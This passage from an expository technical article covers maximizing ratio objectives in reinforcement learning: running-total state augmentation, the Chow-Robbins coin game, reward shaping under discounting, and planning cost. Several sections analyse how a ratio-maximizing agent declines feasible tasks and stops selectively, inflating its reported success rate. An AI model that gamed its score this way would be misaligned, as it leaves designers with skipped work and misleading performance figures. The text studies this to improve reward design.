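The idea of enlarging the state to make the reward per-step is older than its use with ratios. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) considers a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. Their method labels each state with the relevant history, such as whether a request is outstanding. They prove that a policy has the same value in the expanded process as in the original, and that an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other. Their labels are logical statements about the past, whereas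 a ratio requires numbers. They also warn that finding a small set of labels takes considerable cleverness, and that the number of states is usually the main factor in how much computation is needed to solve such a problem.

According to Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Kreps outlined a similar running statistic in 1977. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) adds any number of accumulated costs to the state and obtains a standard process with a single cost at the end.

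### The coin game with at most three tosses

The coin game is small enough to solve by hand if we limit it to three tosses. The state needs only the number of heads $N$ and the number of tosses $D$. (The last toss no longer matters, because $N$ already includes it.)

Backward induction starts after the third toss, when the player must stop and receives $N/3$. After two tosses, the value of continuing is the average of the payoffs from the two results of the third toss. With one head in two tosses, for example, the third toss leads to 2/3 or 1/3, which average 1/2. We then use the value of the better option, stopping or continuing, in each two-toss state to value the one-toss states.

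| Heads | Tosses | Payoff for stopping | Expected payoff for going on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5/6 | stop |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | go on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | stop |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | go on |
| 0 | 0 | not allowed | 2/3 | go on |

The value of going on from 0 heads in 1 toss is the average of 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1/3. The value of the whole game is the average of 1 and 1/3, which is 2/3.

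Because the player is indifferent at one head in two tosses, stopping at the first head is also optimal. That rule has expected value $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and requires no record of earlier tosses. The three-toss game therefore illustrates the method but is too short to show that the totals are necessary.

The running totals become necessary when a fourth toss is allowed. A player with one head in two tosses can then expect about 0.521 by continuing, compared with 0.5 by stopping. So a player whose first head came on the second toss should continue, while a player whose first toss was heads should still stop. Without the totals, these players would be in the same state, because both have just thrown heads. The best rule averages 0.693, compared with 0.682 for stopping at the first head.

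With no limit on tosses, the advantage of continuing is larger. Medina and Zeilberger (2009), in *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question*, report that continuing from one head in two tosses is worth more than 0.6181. The table above doesn't show this because a player with only one toss left can't continue after a bad result.

### When the state also needs a clock

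The totals are sufficient if the state includes everything else that affects the rest of the run. A time limit can violate this condition if the state leaves out the time remaining. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two states. In state A, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. In B, it loses 1 at every step and can't leave. The run ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best plan is to wait in A and jump at the last step. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't follow this plan, and the best it can do is never jump.

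In the coin game, $D$ already serves as a clock because it rises by 1 with every toss. But if the game has a time limit and the player can let time pass without tossing, the state also needs the time left, because the best choice can differ for the same numbers of heads and tosses. Suppose a player has two heads in three tosses. With one step left, the player should stop, because a fourth toss gives 3/4 or 2/4, which average 0.625. Medina and Zeilberger found that with no limit, the player should go on, for an expected payoff above 0.6693 instead of 2/3.

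If the limit is always the same, the time elapsed works as well, and the agent can count it from the start of the run. The state also needs a clock if the transition probabilities change with time, for example if tasks are harder at night. It doesn't need a clock if those probabilities are fixed and a run ends only when the agent chooses to end it or when an event recorded in the state occurs.

Developers sometimes impose a time limit only for convenience, for example to give the agent more varied experience during training. Pardo and colleagues recommend that when such a limit cuts a run short, the learning algorithm should use its estimate of the last state's value rather than treat the cut as the end of the run. For a ratio objective, that estimate is $V(s,N,D)$. Rewarding the agent with $N/D$ at the cut would teach it to have a good ratio at an arbitrary moment.

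Discounting makes later steps count for less in both $N$ and $D$, so the weight of the next step depends on the step number. Ávila Pires and colleagues avoid having to track the step number by rescaling the totals. After each step, they add the new quantity to the total and divide the result by the discount factor $\gamma$, so the next step always has a weight of 1. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies $N$ and $D$ by the same number.

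### Paying for each change in the ratio

A terminal reward gives the agent no feedback until the run is over. The difference reward gives feedback at each step, and it is a per-step reward now that the state contains the totals. If the running ratio goes from 1 to 1/2 to 2/3, the rewards are 1, −1/2 and 1/6. They add up to the final ratio, 2/3, because each intermediate ratio is added once and subtracted once.

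We can rewrite the change caused by one step. Putting both ratios over a common denominator gives

$$\frac{N+n}{D+d}-\frac{N}{D}=\frac{D(N+n)-N(D+d)}{D(D+d)}=\frac{Dn-Nd}{D(D+d)}=\frac{n-\frac{N}{D}\,d}{D+d}.$$

The numerator resembles the linearized reward $n-\lambda d$, with the agent's running ratio $N/D$ in place of $\lambda$. Unlike $\lambda$, $N/D$ can change at each step, and the weight $1/(D+d)$ shrinks as $D$ grows.

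| Record so far | Price $N/D$ | Reward for a success | Reward for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 out of 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.9 | 0.009 | −0.082 |
| 50 out of 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

Records of 1 out of 2 and 50 out of 100 have the same ratio, but the next attempt changes the shorter record's ratio about 34 times as much.

The identity gives only the immediate effect of a step, so an agent that maximized each reward separately could still choose badly. At one head in two tosses, the reward for the next toss is 1/6 or −1/6, which average to zero. But if two tosses remain, tossing is better than stopping, because the player can stop after heads and toss again after tails. The agent still needs to solve the Bellman equation, or learn an estimate of its solution, to account for these later choices.

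At the start of a run, $N/D$ is undefined. We can set the running ratio to 0 while $D$ is 0, so the reward for the first step that makes $D$ positive is the whole ratio so far. Suppose the production line from the first section starts out broken. A successful repair costs 5 and makes nothing, so the running cost per item stays at 0. One step at medium speed then costs 4 and makes two items, which raises the running cost per item to (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. Setting it to another finite value after the repair would give the same total, because the repair step would add that value and the next step would subtract it. If a run ends with $D=0$, the last reward has to bring the total to the chosen value $c$.

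Ávila Pires and colleagues prove a general version for objectives of the form $\mathbb{E}[f(C)]$, where $C$ is the list of final totals. Without discounting, the per-step reward is $f(C')-f(C)$, the change in $f$ when a step takes the running totals from $C$ to $C'$. They note that a 2011 model of how animals regulate internal states such as hunger already used this kind of reward.

### Discounting breaks the difference reward

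The difference rewards add up to the final ratio only if they all have the same weight. Suppose a success brings the running ratio to 1 and a failure then lowers it to 1/2. The rewards are 1 and −1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted sum is $1-0.9\times\tfrac12=0.55$ instead of 0.5.

Write $\rho_t$ for the running ratio after step $t$, with $\rho_0=0$. The discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(\rho_t-\rho_{t-1})=\gamma^{T-1}\rho_T+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t .$$

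The last term rewards the agent for having a high ratio along the way, so early successes count for more than late ones. The factor $\gamma^{T-1}$ introduces a different error by shrinking the final ratio more in long runs than in short ones.

Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same problem with an agent that simplifies summaries of the shape of data and receives a reward for each improvement. She suggests either giving a single reward at the end of the episode or using potential-based shaping, which in its general form adds $\gamma\Phi(\text{next state})-\Phi(\text{current state})$ to each reward, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state.

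For a ratio, we can keep the terminal reward $N/D$ and use the running ratio as the potential, setting it to zero once the run ends. In the two-attempt run, the reward is then $0.9\times1-0=0.9$ on the first step and $\tfrac12-1=-\tfrac12$ on the last. Their discounted sum is $0.9-0.45=0.45$, the same as with the terminal reward alone. With $\gamma=1$, the terminal reward plus shaping equals the difference reward.

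Shaping therefore removes the bonus for early successes, but it doesn't correct for the length of the run, as a longer run shows.

| Scoring rule | Success, then failure | Failure, then success | Failure, two successes, failure, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Difference reward, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.529 |
| Terminal reward with or without shaping, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.394 |
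| Either reward, $\gamma=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With discounting, both rewards rank the longest run below a run with a lower ratio. If every run has the same length, a discounted terminal reward still ranks policies correctly, because discounting multiplies every ratio by the same factor. If lengths vary, the simplest fix is to remove discounting, which is safe when runs always end. Dividing each difference reward by $\gamma^{t-1}$ also makes the discounted sum equal the exact ratio, but it requires keeping track of the time step and produces very large rewards late in long runs.

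The general theorem of Ávila Pires and colleagues supports the same repair. Under the theorem, the return can be discounted by a factor $\alpha$ below 1 only if $f(\gamma C)=\alpha f(C)+(1-\alpha)f(0)$ for all totals $C$. Multiplying $N$ and $D$ by $\gamma$ leaves their ratio unchanged, so the condition would require $f(C)=f(0)$ for every $C$, which is true only if $f$ is constant.

The effect of shaping also depends on how the software treats the end of a run. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy can fail if runs end in states with different potentials, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. Setting the potential to zero in every final state restores the guarantee. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), however, reaching the time limit does not count as reaching a final state, so the run's last potential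 stays in the sum. If software for a ratio objective kept that potential but also gave the terminal reward at the time limit, it would count the ratios of those runs almost twice, and the agent could gain by letting the time run out.

### What the larger state restores

The expected ratio is now an expected sum of per-step rewards, but only on the larger state, so the impossibility proof still holds for the original one. Histories with different totals now lead to different states, so dynamic programming can store one best action for when the totals are 0 out of 1 and another for when they are 9 out of 10.

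The policy is memoryless in the new process, although it depends on history in the original one. Any algorithm for ordinary decision processes can search for it without modification, and guarantees such as the convergence of Q-learning hold under their usual conditions.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original states and rewards but changes how the algorithm combines the rewards. To optimize an average, for example, the algorithm tracks a count and a sum and divides the sum by the count. It works backwards from the end of the run, so the count and sum for a state describe the rewards still to come. This avoids a larger state, but the policy still depends only on the original state. It therefore can't stop after 9 out of 10 and continue after 0 out of 1 if both records lead to the same state.

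*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that the agent needs the running totals whenever it acts, even after it has stopped learning, unless the original state already determines them. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs to observe rewards, but an agent with running totals must keep measuring $n$ and $d$. This can be difficult for a robot that trained with motion-capture cameras or other sensors that it won't have after deployment.

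Replacing the missing measurements with averages can make the policy worse than one designed to work without them. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, a run's score is the smaller of two totals. One route first adds 4 to either total at random, and the agent then chooses which total receives another 4. Another route always adds 3 to each total. On the first route, an agent that can see the totals evens them out and always scores 4. If it instead relies on a learned model of the average reward, its estimate for each total is 2, so it can't tell which one is behind. It then chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. An agent designed to work without seeing the totals should take the second route and score 3.

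## What the best policy does with its record

With no limit on the number of tosses, the coin game shows how much an agent may have to remember to maximize an expected ratio. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that a best stopping rule exists, but no one has yet proved a formula for it that is exact at every toss. We can compare simpler rules by what a player must remember to follow them.

| What the player remembers | Rule | Average fraction of heads |
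|---|---|---|
| nothing | any | 1/2 |
| the last toss | stop at the first head | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| the lead of heads over tails | stop when first ahead | π/4 ≈ 0.785 |
| heads and tosses | the best rule | ≈ 0.79295 |

A player who remembers nothing can't use the results to decide when to stop, so the average stays at 1/2. Stopping at the first head gives the same value as in the family puzzle, with heads in place of boys.

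Propp proves the value π/4 by counting sequences. A player who stops when first ahead does so after an odd number of tosses, $2k+1$, of which $k+1$ are heads. The number of sequences that end this way is the Catalan number $\binom{2k}{k}/(k+1)$, and each has probability $2^{-(2k+1)}$. When we multiply by the fraction of heads, $(k+1)/(2k+1)$, the factor $k+1$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N}{D}\right]=\frac12\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{4^k(2k+1)}\binom{2k}{k}=\frac12\arcsin(1)=\frac{\pi}{4}.$$

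Bruss and Paindaveine (2025), in *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*, prove that waiting for a bigger lead lowers the average. It is ln 2 for a lead of two and about 0.644 for a lead of three, and it approaches 1/2 as the lead grows. Stopping at the first head also gives ln 2, which follows from Viana's general formula. If a player stops when the heads equal $w$ times the tails plus $k$, the average depends only on $(w+1)/k$, which is 1 for both rules. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2026), in *Estimating Many Constants With a Coin*, provide software that computes many other constants from rules of this kind.

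Most of the benefit of memory therefore comes from knowing the lead alone. Knowing both totals adds less than 1% to the average, and even that gain requires a willingness to play long games, according to figures Julian Wiseman computed in 2005. He considered a player who uses both totals freely until the eighth tail, and after that can only stop or wait until heads and tails are level. This player averages at most 0.7852, slightly less than one who tracks only the lead but has no such limit.

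### Why neither the lead nor the ratio is enough

The best rule sometimes makes different choices for two records with the same lead or the same ratio. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) lists the best choices for nearly all records of up to 1,000 tosses. Below, 5–3 means five heads and three tails.

| Lead | Last record at which to stop | Fraction of heads there | First record at which to go on | Fraction of heads there |
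|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 1.000 | 2–1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 5–3 | 0.625 | 6–4 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 9–6 | 0.600 | 10–7 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 16–12 | 0.571 | 17–13 | 0.567 |
| 8 | 54–46 | 0.540 | 55–47 | 0.539 |

With a lead of two, the player should stop at 5–3 but go on at 6–4, because going on risks less at 6–4. The player can always secure at least 1/2 by waiting until heads and tails are level, which eventually happens with probability 1. Going on therefore risks at most 0.125 at 5–3, where the player has 0.625, and at most 0.1 at 6–4.

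The ratio alone isn't enough to decide when to stop, either. Both 2–1 and 4–2 are two-thirds heads, but the player should go on at 2–1 and stop at 4–2. The possible loss is the same in both cases, but the next head raises the ratio more when the record is shorter, to 0.75 from 2–1 and only to 0.714 from 4–2.

### Proving that it is right to stop

We can show that continuing is better by finding one plan for continuing that beats stopping, but to show that stopping is better, we have to rule out every plan for continuing, including those that last for millions of tosses. We can't use backward induction to do this because an unlimited game has no last toss to start from.

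Häggström and Wästlund get around this by putting a lower and an upper bound on the game's value at a distant horizon of ten million tosses. The lower bound is whichever is larger of the current ratio and 1/2. For the upper bound, they imagine a player who knows every future toss and stops at the highest ratio that will ever occur. No real player can do better than that. They prove that this clairvoyant player expects at most

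$$\max\left(\frac{N}{D},\frac12\right)+\min\left(\frac14\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{D}},\ \frac{1}{2\,|2N-D|}\right),$$

where $|2N-D|$ is the difference between heads and tails. At the horizon, the two bounds are at most 0.00014 apart.

The proof bounds the probability that the fraction of heads ever exceeds a level $p > 1/2$. Suppose the fraction needs at least $k$ more tosses to exceed $p$. Given that it does, the next $k$ tosses are all heads with probability at least $p^k$, because heads must be unusually common. But the overall probability of $k$ heads in a row is only $2^{-k}$, so the probability of exceeding $p$ is at most $1/(2p)^k$. Integrating this bound over $p$ gives the bound on the clairvoyant player's average.

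Working backwards from the horizon doesn't widen the gap between the upper and lower bounds, because each step only averages two values or takes the larger of two. If the upper bound on the value of continuing is below the current ratio, the player should stop. The closest case they describe is 16–12, where stopping is worth 0.5714286. With a horizon of one million tosses, the upper bound on continuing was 0.5714326, too high to settle the question. With ten million, the bounds show that continuing is worth between 0.5714192 and 0.5714278, so stopping is better, but by less than 0.00001.

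Seven records within the first 1,000 tosses remained open, beginning with 116–104. Christensen and Fischer (2019), in *On the Sn/n-Problem*, showed that the player should stop at all seven. They used a tighter upper bound, the value of a similar game in which the lead follows Brownian motion, a continuous random path. They proved that the player of this game always does at least as well as the coin player. Larry Shepp and LeRoy Walker had each solved the Brownian game in 1969.

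This bound shows that the player should stop at 5–3. A head leads to 6–3, where the player should stop with 0.6667. A tail leads to 5–4, which is worth at most 0.5821. The average is therefore at most 0.6244, just below the 0.625 from stopping at 5–3. Christensen and Fischer also worked out the best choice for every record of up to 100,000 tosses, and found that the value of the whole game lies between 0.7929535064082 and 0.7929535064091.

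### A formula for the boundary

In the continuous game, the player stops when the lead reaches $0.8399\sqrt{t}$ at time $t$. In the coin game the lead moves in whole steps, which lowers the boundary by about one half. After $n$ tosses, the player should therefore stop at a lead of roughly

$$0.84\sqrt{n}-0.5 .$$

After 100 tosses this is 7.9, so the player stops at 54–46 but goes on at 53–47.

This approximation gives the wrong decision for a few short records. After 17 tosses it is 2.96, which suggests stopping at 10–7, a lead of 3, when it is better to continue. John Elton proved in *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for almost all n* that the next term is about $0.215\,n^{-1/4}$. Adding it raises the figure for 17 tosses to 3.07, which corrects the mistake. With this term, rounding the boundary up to a whole number gives the right threshold for almost all $n$. One exception is $n=8$,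 where the formula gives 2.003 and rounds up to 3, but the correct stop is at 5–3, a lead of 2.

In November 2026, Vecer proved Elton's conjecture that the remaining error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is a sharper limit than the earlier one. The rounded formula therefore fails for at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}$ of the first $N$ values of $n$. His proof averages the errors over a range of leads, so the errors caused by the whole-number steps largely cancel. An exact rule for every $n$ would still have to handle the cases where the boundary falls very close to a whole number.

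### When one number is enough

Suppose the player only wants to finish with a ratio of at least $c$ and gains nothing from exceeding it. The final record meets this target exactly when $N-cD\ge 0$. Each step changes $N-cD$ by $n-cd$, whatever the earlier totals were, so the player can track this one number and forget $N$ and $D$. (With a limited number of tosses, the player also needs to know how many remain.)

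For a target of three-quarters heads, $N-cD$ is −1/4 at both 2–1 and 5–2. Each head adds 1/4 and each tail subtracts 3/4. If $x$ is the chance of ever gaining 1/4, then

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x^4,$$

because after a tail the player has to gain 1/4 four times. The relevant solution is about 0.544, so the player has a 54.4% chance of reaching the target from either record and should go on in both cases. Someone maximizing the expected ratio should go on at 2–1 and stop at 5–2.

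Each step changes $N-cD$ by the linearized reward with coefficient $c$. To maximize the ratio of expected totals, the agent maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, which doesn't require knowing the sum so far. If the objective is instead to reach a target, the agent maximizes the probability that the sum ends at zero or above, which depends on the sum so far.

### Which tasks the agent accepts

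Suppose an agent can accept or decline tasks, and its score is its expected success rate. If it has $N$ successes in $D$ attempts, accepts a task with success chance $p$ and then stops, its expected ratio is $(N+p)/(D+1)$. This is higher than $N/D$ exactly when $p$ is higher than $N/D$. An agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts therefore declines a task with a 70% chance of success, which would lower its expected ratio to 0.882. With 5 successes in 10 attempts, it accepts the same task, which raises its expected ratio to 0.518.

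This rule is exact for the last decision in a run. Before that, an attempt also changes what the agent will do next, which can make it worth accepting a task that the rule rejects. The player at 2–1 is in this position, with a ratio of 0.667 and a coin that gives heads half the time.

| How long the player may go on from 2–1 | Expected ratio |
|---|---|
| stop now | 0.667 |
| one more toss | 0.625 |
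| free choice until the fourth tail, then stop or wait until level | 0.655 |
| no limit | more than 0.669 |

The figure for play until the fourth tail comes from Wiseman's tables, and the figure for unlimited play comes from Medina and Zeilberger. A player who gets a head can stop and keep the gain, while a player who gets a tail has more chances to recover the longer play may continue. The next toss becomes worthwhile only when there are enough of these chances.

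Looking one step ahead would be enough if an unfavourable next attempt meant that all later ones were unfavourable too. In a paper for the Fourth Berkeley Symposium, Chow and Robbins called this the monotone case. The coin game isn't monotone, because the next toss lowers the expected ratio at 2–1 but raises it two tails later, at 2–3.

Looking ahead can also make the agent more selective. Suppose it has 1 success in 2 attempts, and the only tasks left are one with a 60% chance of success followed by one that is sure to succeed. The one-step rule accepts the 60% task because 0.6 is more than 0.5. But taking both tasks gives an expected ratio of $2.6/4=0.65$, while taking only the sure one gives 2/3. By the same arithmetic as in the one-step rule, an attempt raises the expected final ratio only if its chance of success is higher than the success ratio of all the other attempts in the run,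 past and future. Here that ratio is 2/3, so the agent should skip the 60% task.

Neither effect makes the 70% task worth attempting for the agent with a record of 9 out of 10. It should decline every such task, even if it could attempt as many as it liked and stop whenever it chose.

### After a lucky start, and after an unlucky one

An agent that succeeds at its first attempt has a ratio of 1, which it can't improve. From then on it declines every task that might fail. If all its tasks have a 70% chance of success, 70% of its runs consist of a single attempt. In the coin game, half the games end after one toss.

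After an unlucky start, the agent instead lets the denominator grow, making many more attempts to dilute the early failures. Under the rule "stop when first ahead", about 8% of games last more than 100 tosses and 2.5% last more than 1,000. The average length is infinite for both this rule and the best rule, because both always stop with more heads than tails. If the average length were finite, the average lead at the end would have to be zero, as in the family puzzle. If attempts use time or energy, the agent may waste a great deal of both on repairing a poor ratio, because the score doesn't count them separately.

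The final ratio is also a poor guide to ability, because the player stops and announces the record once it looks good. Bruss and Paindaveine describe this as reporting only on success, and they give a formula for the resulting bias. An agent that succeeds at 75% of its attempts, and stops when its successes first outnumber its failures, reports a success rate of 90.7% on average. An agent with a true rate of 50% reports 78.5% on average by the same method, which is higher than the 75% that the better agent would report on average after a fixed number of attempts.

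### Baseball hitters near .300

People whose employers or fans judge them by an average sometimes behave this way. A baseball hitter's batting average is hits divided by at-bats, and .300 is a traditional mark of a good season. A walk, which sends the batter to first base without a hit, changes neither total. In *Round Numbers as Goals*, Devin Pope and Uri Simonsohn found that professional hitters adjust their behaviour near the end of a season to finish just above .300. They were nearly four times as likely to finish at .300 as at .299.

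Hitters want another at-bat when their average is just below .300, but not when it is just above. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Sniffing .300, hitters hunker down on their final chances* (2010), none of the 61 hitters who came to their last plate appearance at .299 drew a walk. The article also reports that David Ortiz singled to reach .300 in the final game of a season and accepted a walk in his next appearance, after which his manager took him out to preserve the average.

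The same article reports that hitters at .299 or .300 batted .463 in their last at-bat, and attributes this to greater motivation. *Do Motivated Players Have Higher Batting Averages?* (Scott and Birnbaum, 2010) argues that it is an effect of stopping. The paper examines 121 final plate appearances in which a hit would lift the batter to .300. These batters hit .491, but after 50 of the appearances, the batter's season seemed to have been cut short, because a substitute replaced him or he sat out the remaining games. Without those 50, the average was .299.

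That comparison has a weakness because the result of the at-bat influenced which cases they removed. Their other test avoids this by including every such appearance in a team's last two games, whether or not it was the batter's last. These batters hit .299, almost exactly their season average. So there is good evidence that hitters choose when to end their season, but little evidence that they hit better when .300 is at stake.

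Most of these hitters probably cared more about reaching .300 than about maximizing their expected average. A player trying to finish with the highest possible average would also have a reason to stop after a good spell at .280 or .320. But Pope and Simonsohn found that the share of hitters finishing at each average changed smoothly from .280 to .320, except for the jump at .300. The evidence therefore shows that people will stop to protect a ratio, but it doesn't test the acceptance rule for an agent that maximizes its expected ratio.

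### Changing the score

Requiring a minimum number of attempts makes early luck less valuable. If the coin player has to toss at least twice, the value of the game falls from 0.793 to about 0.697. In the continuous version, the advantage over 1/2 after $m$ required tosses is about $0.28/\sqrt{m}$, so even after 100 required tosses a good player can expect about 0.528.

The agent can still stop as soon as it reaches the minimum. In an example from Scott and Birnbaum, players have up to twelve at-bats and earn a bonus for hitting .300 in at least ten. A player with exactly three hits after ten at-bats stops, because he would lose the bonus if he made an out. Setting the maximum equal to the minimum fixes the denominator and removes the choice of when to stop.

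Pseudo-counts, imaginary attempts added to the record before the run starts, have a more gradual effect. With one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the coin game starts from 1–1. If the first toss is a head, the record becomes 2–1 and the player should go on, whereas in the original game the player would stop after a first head. The value of this game is about 0.618, according to Medina and Zeilberger's figure for 1–1. With 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails, the value is at most 0.519, by Christensen and Fischer's upper bound.

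For the agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts, adding ten imaginary successes and ten imaginary failures gives a record of 19 out of 30, or 0.633, so it now accepts the 70% task. The same addition changes a longer record less. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the adjusted ratio is 0.833, and the agent declines the task. The success rate of the imaginary attempts also matters. If the designer adds nine successes and one failure, and every real task has a 70% chance of success, the best plan is to attempt nothing and score 0.9.

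Pooling several runs before dividing also reduces the benefit of luck. If ten players each stop when first ahead, Viana's formula gives an expected pooled fraction of 0.549, compared with 0.785 for the average of their separate fractions. If the objective is the ratio of expected totals, the agent compares every task with the same fixed threshold, so its record no longer affects whether it accepts the 70% task.

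That makes the agent consistent, but not willing to try hard tasks. If the agent could spend its time on 90% tasks instead, its threshold for accepting a task would be at least 0.9, and it would never accept a 70% task. If the designer wants the agent to try hard tasks, the denominator can count every task offered, including those the agent declines. Declining then lowers the ratio as much as failing does, so any chance of success makes a task worth attempting.

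### When selective stopping is what the designer wants

Declining tasks is sometimes useful. For example, a company may want a repair robot to leave alone any machine it would probably damage. But the robot's decision, like that of the surgeons who care only about their success rates, should depend on the chance of success and how much harm a failure would do, not on how earlier jobs went. A fixed penalty for each attempt, or a penalty for each failure, achieves this better than an expected ratio.

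Letting the record influence the decision makes sense when the final ratio is itself the reward, as in the coin game. Something similar may be true of a hitter whose reputation depends on finishing at .300. Ortiz told the newspaper that a single point makes "a huge difference" in baseball, and his manager removed him from a game that the report calls meaningless. Removing him for the sake of his average did the team very little harm, but it would have mattered in a game that decided the season, because he was one of the team's best hitters.

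## How many states the running totals add, and what planning then costs

If a designer wants to optimize the expected ratio, the agent needs its running totals, which make the planning problem larger. A ratio adds only two variables to the state, however long the run lasts. But each variable can take many values, and dynamic programming stores an entry for every combination of those values with every original state.

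### How many variables an objective needs

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which a fixed number of extra variables is enough. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $h_t$ be the agent's memory just before that reward, a list of $k$ numbers. There must be two rules, $u$ and $g$, such that

$$h_{t+1}=u(h_t,r_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(r_0,\dots,r_t)=g(h_t,r_t),$$

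with the same $k$ for runs of every length. The first rule updates the memory, and the second computes the objective $f$ from it.

An earlier method by Cui and Yu stores only the objective's latest value, so it covers a narrower class of objectives. That value is enough for the maximum reward, because the old maximum and the new reward determine the new maximum, but not for a ratio, because how much the next attempt changes a ratio depends on the number of attempts so far. The method is also limited to deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result.

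The general condition can be hard to check, so the paper adds a simpler one that is sufficient but not necessary. It covers any objective that depends only on the number of steps and on $k$ running quantities, each updated by repeating one operation, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger value. The agent then needs to track at most $k+1$ variables, including a step counter. The average reward needs two, a sum and a count. The Sharpe ratio needs three, because it also depends on the squared returns. The paper assumes one reward per step, but the condition extends directly to a ratio if we treat the pair $(n,d)$ as the reward. The sums $N$ and $D$ are then enough, because $N/D$ doesn't depend on the number of steps. A median can't be tracked with so few variables, because almost any earlier reward can become the middle one after enough high or low rewards.

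The number of variables is a poor measure of the problem's size. If $D$ stays below 1,000, the single number $1000N+D$ stores both totals, but it takes as many values as there are pairs $(N, D)$. With unlimited digits, one real number could even encode the whole history, so the general condition excludes nothing unless we also restrict the rules, for example to continuous functions. For a planner that works through a table, the number of distinct values matters more than the number of variables.

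### Counting the pairs

Suppose the ratio is successes per attempt, and a run has at most $T$ attempts. Then $0\le N\le D\le T$. For each value of $D$ there are $D+1$ possible values of $N$, so the number of pairs is

$$1+2+\dots+(T+1)=\frac{(T+1)(T+2)}{2}.$$

If the limit applies to steps rather than attempts, and the agent can take a step without making an attempt, the state must also include the number of steps elapsed. The count then becomes $(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)/6$.

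| Limit $T$ | Pairs of totals | Pairs with a clock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 |

With 1,000 original states and a limit of 100 attempts, the augmented process has up to 5.15 million states, though the true number may be smaller because some totals can't occur in some states. Each augmented state has the same actions and the same number of possible successors as the original state it contains, so one pass of dynamic programming takes up to 5,151 times as long. This is still manageable, and storing 5.15 million values at eight bytes each takes about 41 megabytes.

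Other ratios can produce many more pairs of totals, because their totals can rise by more than one per step. Suppose a base station sends up to 50 megabits and uses up to 20 joules in each of 100 steps, both measured in whole units. The totals can then form about ten million pairs. With 1,000 original states, the table would have ten billion entries and need about 80 gigabytes. Measuring energy in tenths of a joule would make the table ten times larger, even though the base station would be no more complicated.

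### When every history has its own total

If the amounts are not small whole numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose an agent considers 20 jobs in turn and can take or skip each one. The first job uses 1 unit of energy, and each later job uses twice as much as the one before. Every set of jobs has a different total, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible totals at the end. The original process needs only 21 states, one for each job and one for the end.

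The example depends on the amounts all being different and their sums never coinciding, not on the amounts being large. Dividing every amount by $2^{20}$ makes them all less than 1 and leaves the number of totals unchanged.

When amounts repeat, there are far fewer totals. If each step adds one of $m$ fixed amounts, the total depends only on how many times each amount occurred, so after $T$ steps there are at most

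$$\binom{T+m-1}{m-1}$$

totals. With three amounts and 20 steps this is 231, although there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Measurements from a real sensor may never repeat exactly, so a planner that uses a table has to round them.

### What rounding does to a ratio

Let the rounded totals be $N'=N+\Delta N$ and $D'=D+\Delta D$. The formula for how one step changes the running ratio also applies here, with the rounding errors in place of $n$ and $d$:

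$$\frac{N'}{D'}-\frac{N}{D}=\frac{\Delta N-\frac{N}{D}\,\Delta D}{D'} .$$

The two rounding errors can partly cancel, because rounding down the numerator lowers the ratio and rounding down the denominator raises it. The remaining error is divided by $D'$, so rounding changes the ratio most when the denominator is small. The table shows four records whose true ratio is 1.5, with both totals rounded down to whole numbers.

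| True totals | Rounded totals | Rounded ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 and 2.4 | 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.85 and 1.9 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 286.35 and 190.9 | 286 and 190 | 1.505 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 | undefined | undefined |

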